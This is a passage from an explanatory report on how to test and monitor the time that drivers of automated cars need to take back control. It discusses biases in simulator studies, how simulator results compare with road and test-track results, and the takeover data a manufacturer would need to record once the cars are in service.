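Even this is too favourable, because drivers improve with practice. The second to ninth takeovers show how experienced users cope, so they can't replace a first takeover, however many there are. If the budget has to work for a new owner, the tester should count only each driver's first takeover and analyse the others separately.

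Discarding data can also hide failures. Liang and colleagues removed 16 of the 513 takeovers because drivers had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switches modes. They removed another 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or equipment faults. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of what predicts takeover performance, but in a test of a budget, a driver who forgets the button has failed unless the real car would hand over control another way.

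### People who know a request is coming

In the Delft simulator, drivers had a ten-minute practice drive, and the takeover request then came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation began. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have learned to anticipate it. An owner might go weeks without an unexpected request and forget what the tone means. The Volvo employees on the test track had 30 minutes of driving before their request, which is more realistic, but they had practised switching the automation off several times that day and knew they might have to take over at any moment.

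A standard set of situations makes different cars easier to compare, but it doesn't stop drivers from expecting a takeover request. *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator course with 12 takeover scenarios on a three-lane motorway, each requiring drivers to understand the traffic before they choose what to do. The course suits the development phase, for which it was designed, but by the twelfth scenario drivers will be expecting a takeover request.

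Volunteers also differ from customers. The Delft participants had to be able to drive without glasses because they wore eye-tracking equipment, a rule that excludes many older drivers. People who come to a laboratory for a driving experiment are also probably less sleepy or bored than a commuter on a Friday evening.

Tests that assign drivers a task, such as a memory game on a dashboard-mounted tablet, miss some of the slowest responses. On the test track, drivers could bring whatever they liked, and one woman was sitting with both feet up on the seat and had a phone and a notebook out when the takeover request came. She needed extra time to move her legs and put her things away.

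Most of these faults make a budget look better than it is. The effect of removing real danger is harder to judge, because drivers may take longer to respond when a crash can't hurt them, or may attempt a lane change they would never risk on the road. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* also warns that people may underestimate their speed in a virtual environment. Simulators are still necessary for the most dangerous cases, because it would be unethical to send hundreds of distracted drivers towards a real wreck with traffic filling the next lane.

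### From the simulator to the road

A simulator has absolute validity if drivers take the same number of seconds in it as on a real road, and relative validity if it reproduces only the direction and relative size of a difference. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System* reports relative validity for a fixed simulator's measures of lane position and following distance. Such a simulator can show which of two budgets is better without showing how many seconds a real driver needs.

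Eriksson compared takeovers on the road and in the simulator. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England and received the same spoken requests, with no hazard, as the 26 people in the Southampton simulator.

| | Simulator | Road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median takeover time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Interquartile range | 1.63 s | 1.16 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

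Drivers took over about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator, but the real car may not be the reason. The Tesla drivers could take over by braking, steering or pushing a stalk, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra driver training, and a safety driver sat beside them. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and Eriksson had reminded everyone that they were responsible for the car.

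Eriksson also cites a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times as support for simulator research, but it comes from sorting both sets of times from fastest to slowest before pairing them. Almost any two sets of takeover times with a few slow responses would correlate strongly after sorting. The long tail is the more useful similarity, since some drivers took more than 15 seconds in a real car as well.

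Drivers don't always take over quickly in real cars. On the test track, the Volvo employees took 2.7 seconds on average to put a hand on the wheel, longer than the 1.8 seconds that Zeeb and colleagues reported from a simulator. They took 4.4 seconds to switch off the automation when the request came nine seconds before the balloon car, and 5.0 seconds when it came 18 seconds before. The vehicle ahead had not yet pulled out, so they had several seconds before they needed to avoid anything, and they had to hold two buttons down for 0.6 seconds.

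All 48 drivers avoided the balloon car. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that their findings do not support the severe effects of automation found in simulators, and they convincingly attribute the difference to the timing of the request. Simulator experiments usually issue it when the hazard appears, so drivers have to put down the phone and find the wheel while the danger approaches. On the test track, even the later request came six seconds before the vehicle ahead pulled out. The result is good evidence that early requests work, but it says little about simulators, since an early request might have worked just as well there. Only 17 drivers received the nine-second request, so a crash rate of up to 16% remains plausible.

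The takeover request itself probably mattered a great deal. In an earlier test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues with a similar scenario, drivers supervised a nearly perfect Level 2 system for 30 minutes and received no warning, and about a third of them crashed. Those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it wouldn't.

Public roads are better for testing routine takeovers. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people four requests each, after five or six minutes of apparent automation. Everyone switched the automation off within ten seconds. That is encouraging for the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157, but with 30 people, up to 9.5% of drivers could still need longer. In 38% of cases, the driver was already looking at the road when the request came. Drivers' responses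 were more strongly linked to where they were looking than to how many requests they had already had.

Practice over several drives may matter more. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, cites two road experiments in which drivers' takeovers became faster from one ride to the next. One of them, reported in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), involved 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco.

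Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran their experiment in Dutch traffic jams in November 2024. Eight professional driving assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took over another 43 times without a request. They mostly kept watching the traffic, so their results are a poor guide to how long a distracted owner needs. They also sat in the back, watched the road on a screen, and knew that a person was driving.

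A sensible order is to compare budgets in a simulator, then check the chosen one on a test track with a soft obstacle, and finally run routine takeovers on public roads. If the track and simulator times differ by a second or more for the same request and hazard, the designer should use the longer time until somebody can explain the difference.

### Signs that a budget is failing in service

Once the cars are on sale, takeover requests will soon have surprised a thousand owners in heavy traffic, which is more than any test before sale will include. The manufacturer can find out whether the time budget is long enough only if the cars record every takeover, including the uneventful ones. Crash reports alone can't provide a failure rate because they don't show how many takeovers went well.

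| Sign | Data needed |
| --- | --- |
| More drivers fail to respond before the car starts to stop | Times of the request, the first input and the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| The slowest drivers leave less and less buffer | First input and distance to the limit, by traffic density |
| Drivers brake or swerve hard after taking over | Acceleration, steering angle, emergency braking |
| Vehicles behind have to brake hard | Rear radar or cameras |
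| Drivers need several attempts to switch off | Every button press, including failed ones |
| Drivers often take over before any request | First input and state of the automation |

The table should include failed button presses because two of the Volvo employees missed the buttons or released them too early. A better switch would fix this problem, which a longer time budget would only hide.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected records of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. Each record covers ten seconds before and after the system switched off, with video of the road ahead, the car's movements, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation. In 65.6% of takeovers by braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system switched off, so a log that recorded only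 the switch-off would give the wrong takeover time for most of these takeovers.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at the switch-off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Taking over did not necessarily cause the danger, because Wang and Zhou selected cases in which the gap was already shrinking, and it will usually keep shrinking until the driver's braking takes effect. Even so, a manufacturer that stops recording at the handover will usually miss the most dangerous moment.

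Level 3 cars need fuller records than these clips. Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without any request, so there may be no request time to record. The clips also don't show where the driver was looking or what was happening behind the car. A clip that starts ten seconds before the switch-off would miss the start of a slow response to a ten-second request, and one that ends ten seconds afterwards would miss part of the steering correction, which can take up to 40 seconds to settle. Linda Pipkorn argues in an article from Chalmers University of Technology that the car should preferably stay responsible for safe driving for some time after the automation switches off. That period is also worth recording.

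A manufacturer can quickly detect a change in the failure rate if its fleet records enough takeovers. Suppose it expects 1% of takeovers to fail and the true rate is 2%. Among 1,000 takeovers, about 20 would fail instead of 10. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three (the square root of 10), so 20 would be a clear warning. But if only one takeover in twenty happens in dense traffic, the fleet needs 20,000 takeovers to detect the same doubling there. Pooling all traffic would hide the increase, because the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.05%.

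Falling use can also hide a problem. Owners who have had a frightening takeover may stop using the system in heavy traffic, which lowers the failure rate because the data no longer include the most vulnerable drivers. The manufacturer should therefore track how often each owner switches the system on and ask those who stop why.

After a crash, the same records help establish whether the car gave too little time or the driver ignored the request. Liang and colleagues expect legal disputes to depend heavily on event data recorders and call for a standard way to interpret the logs. That standard would have to specify whether a hand on the wheel counts as the takeover.
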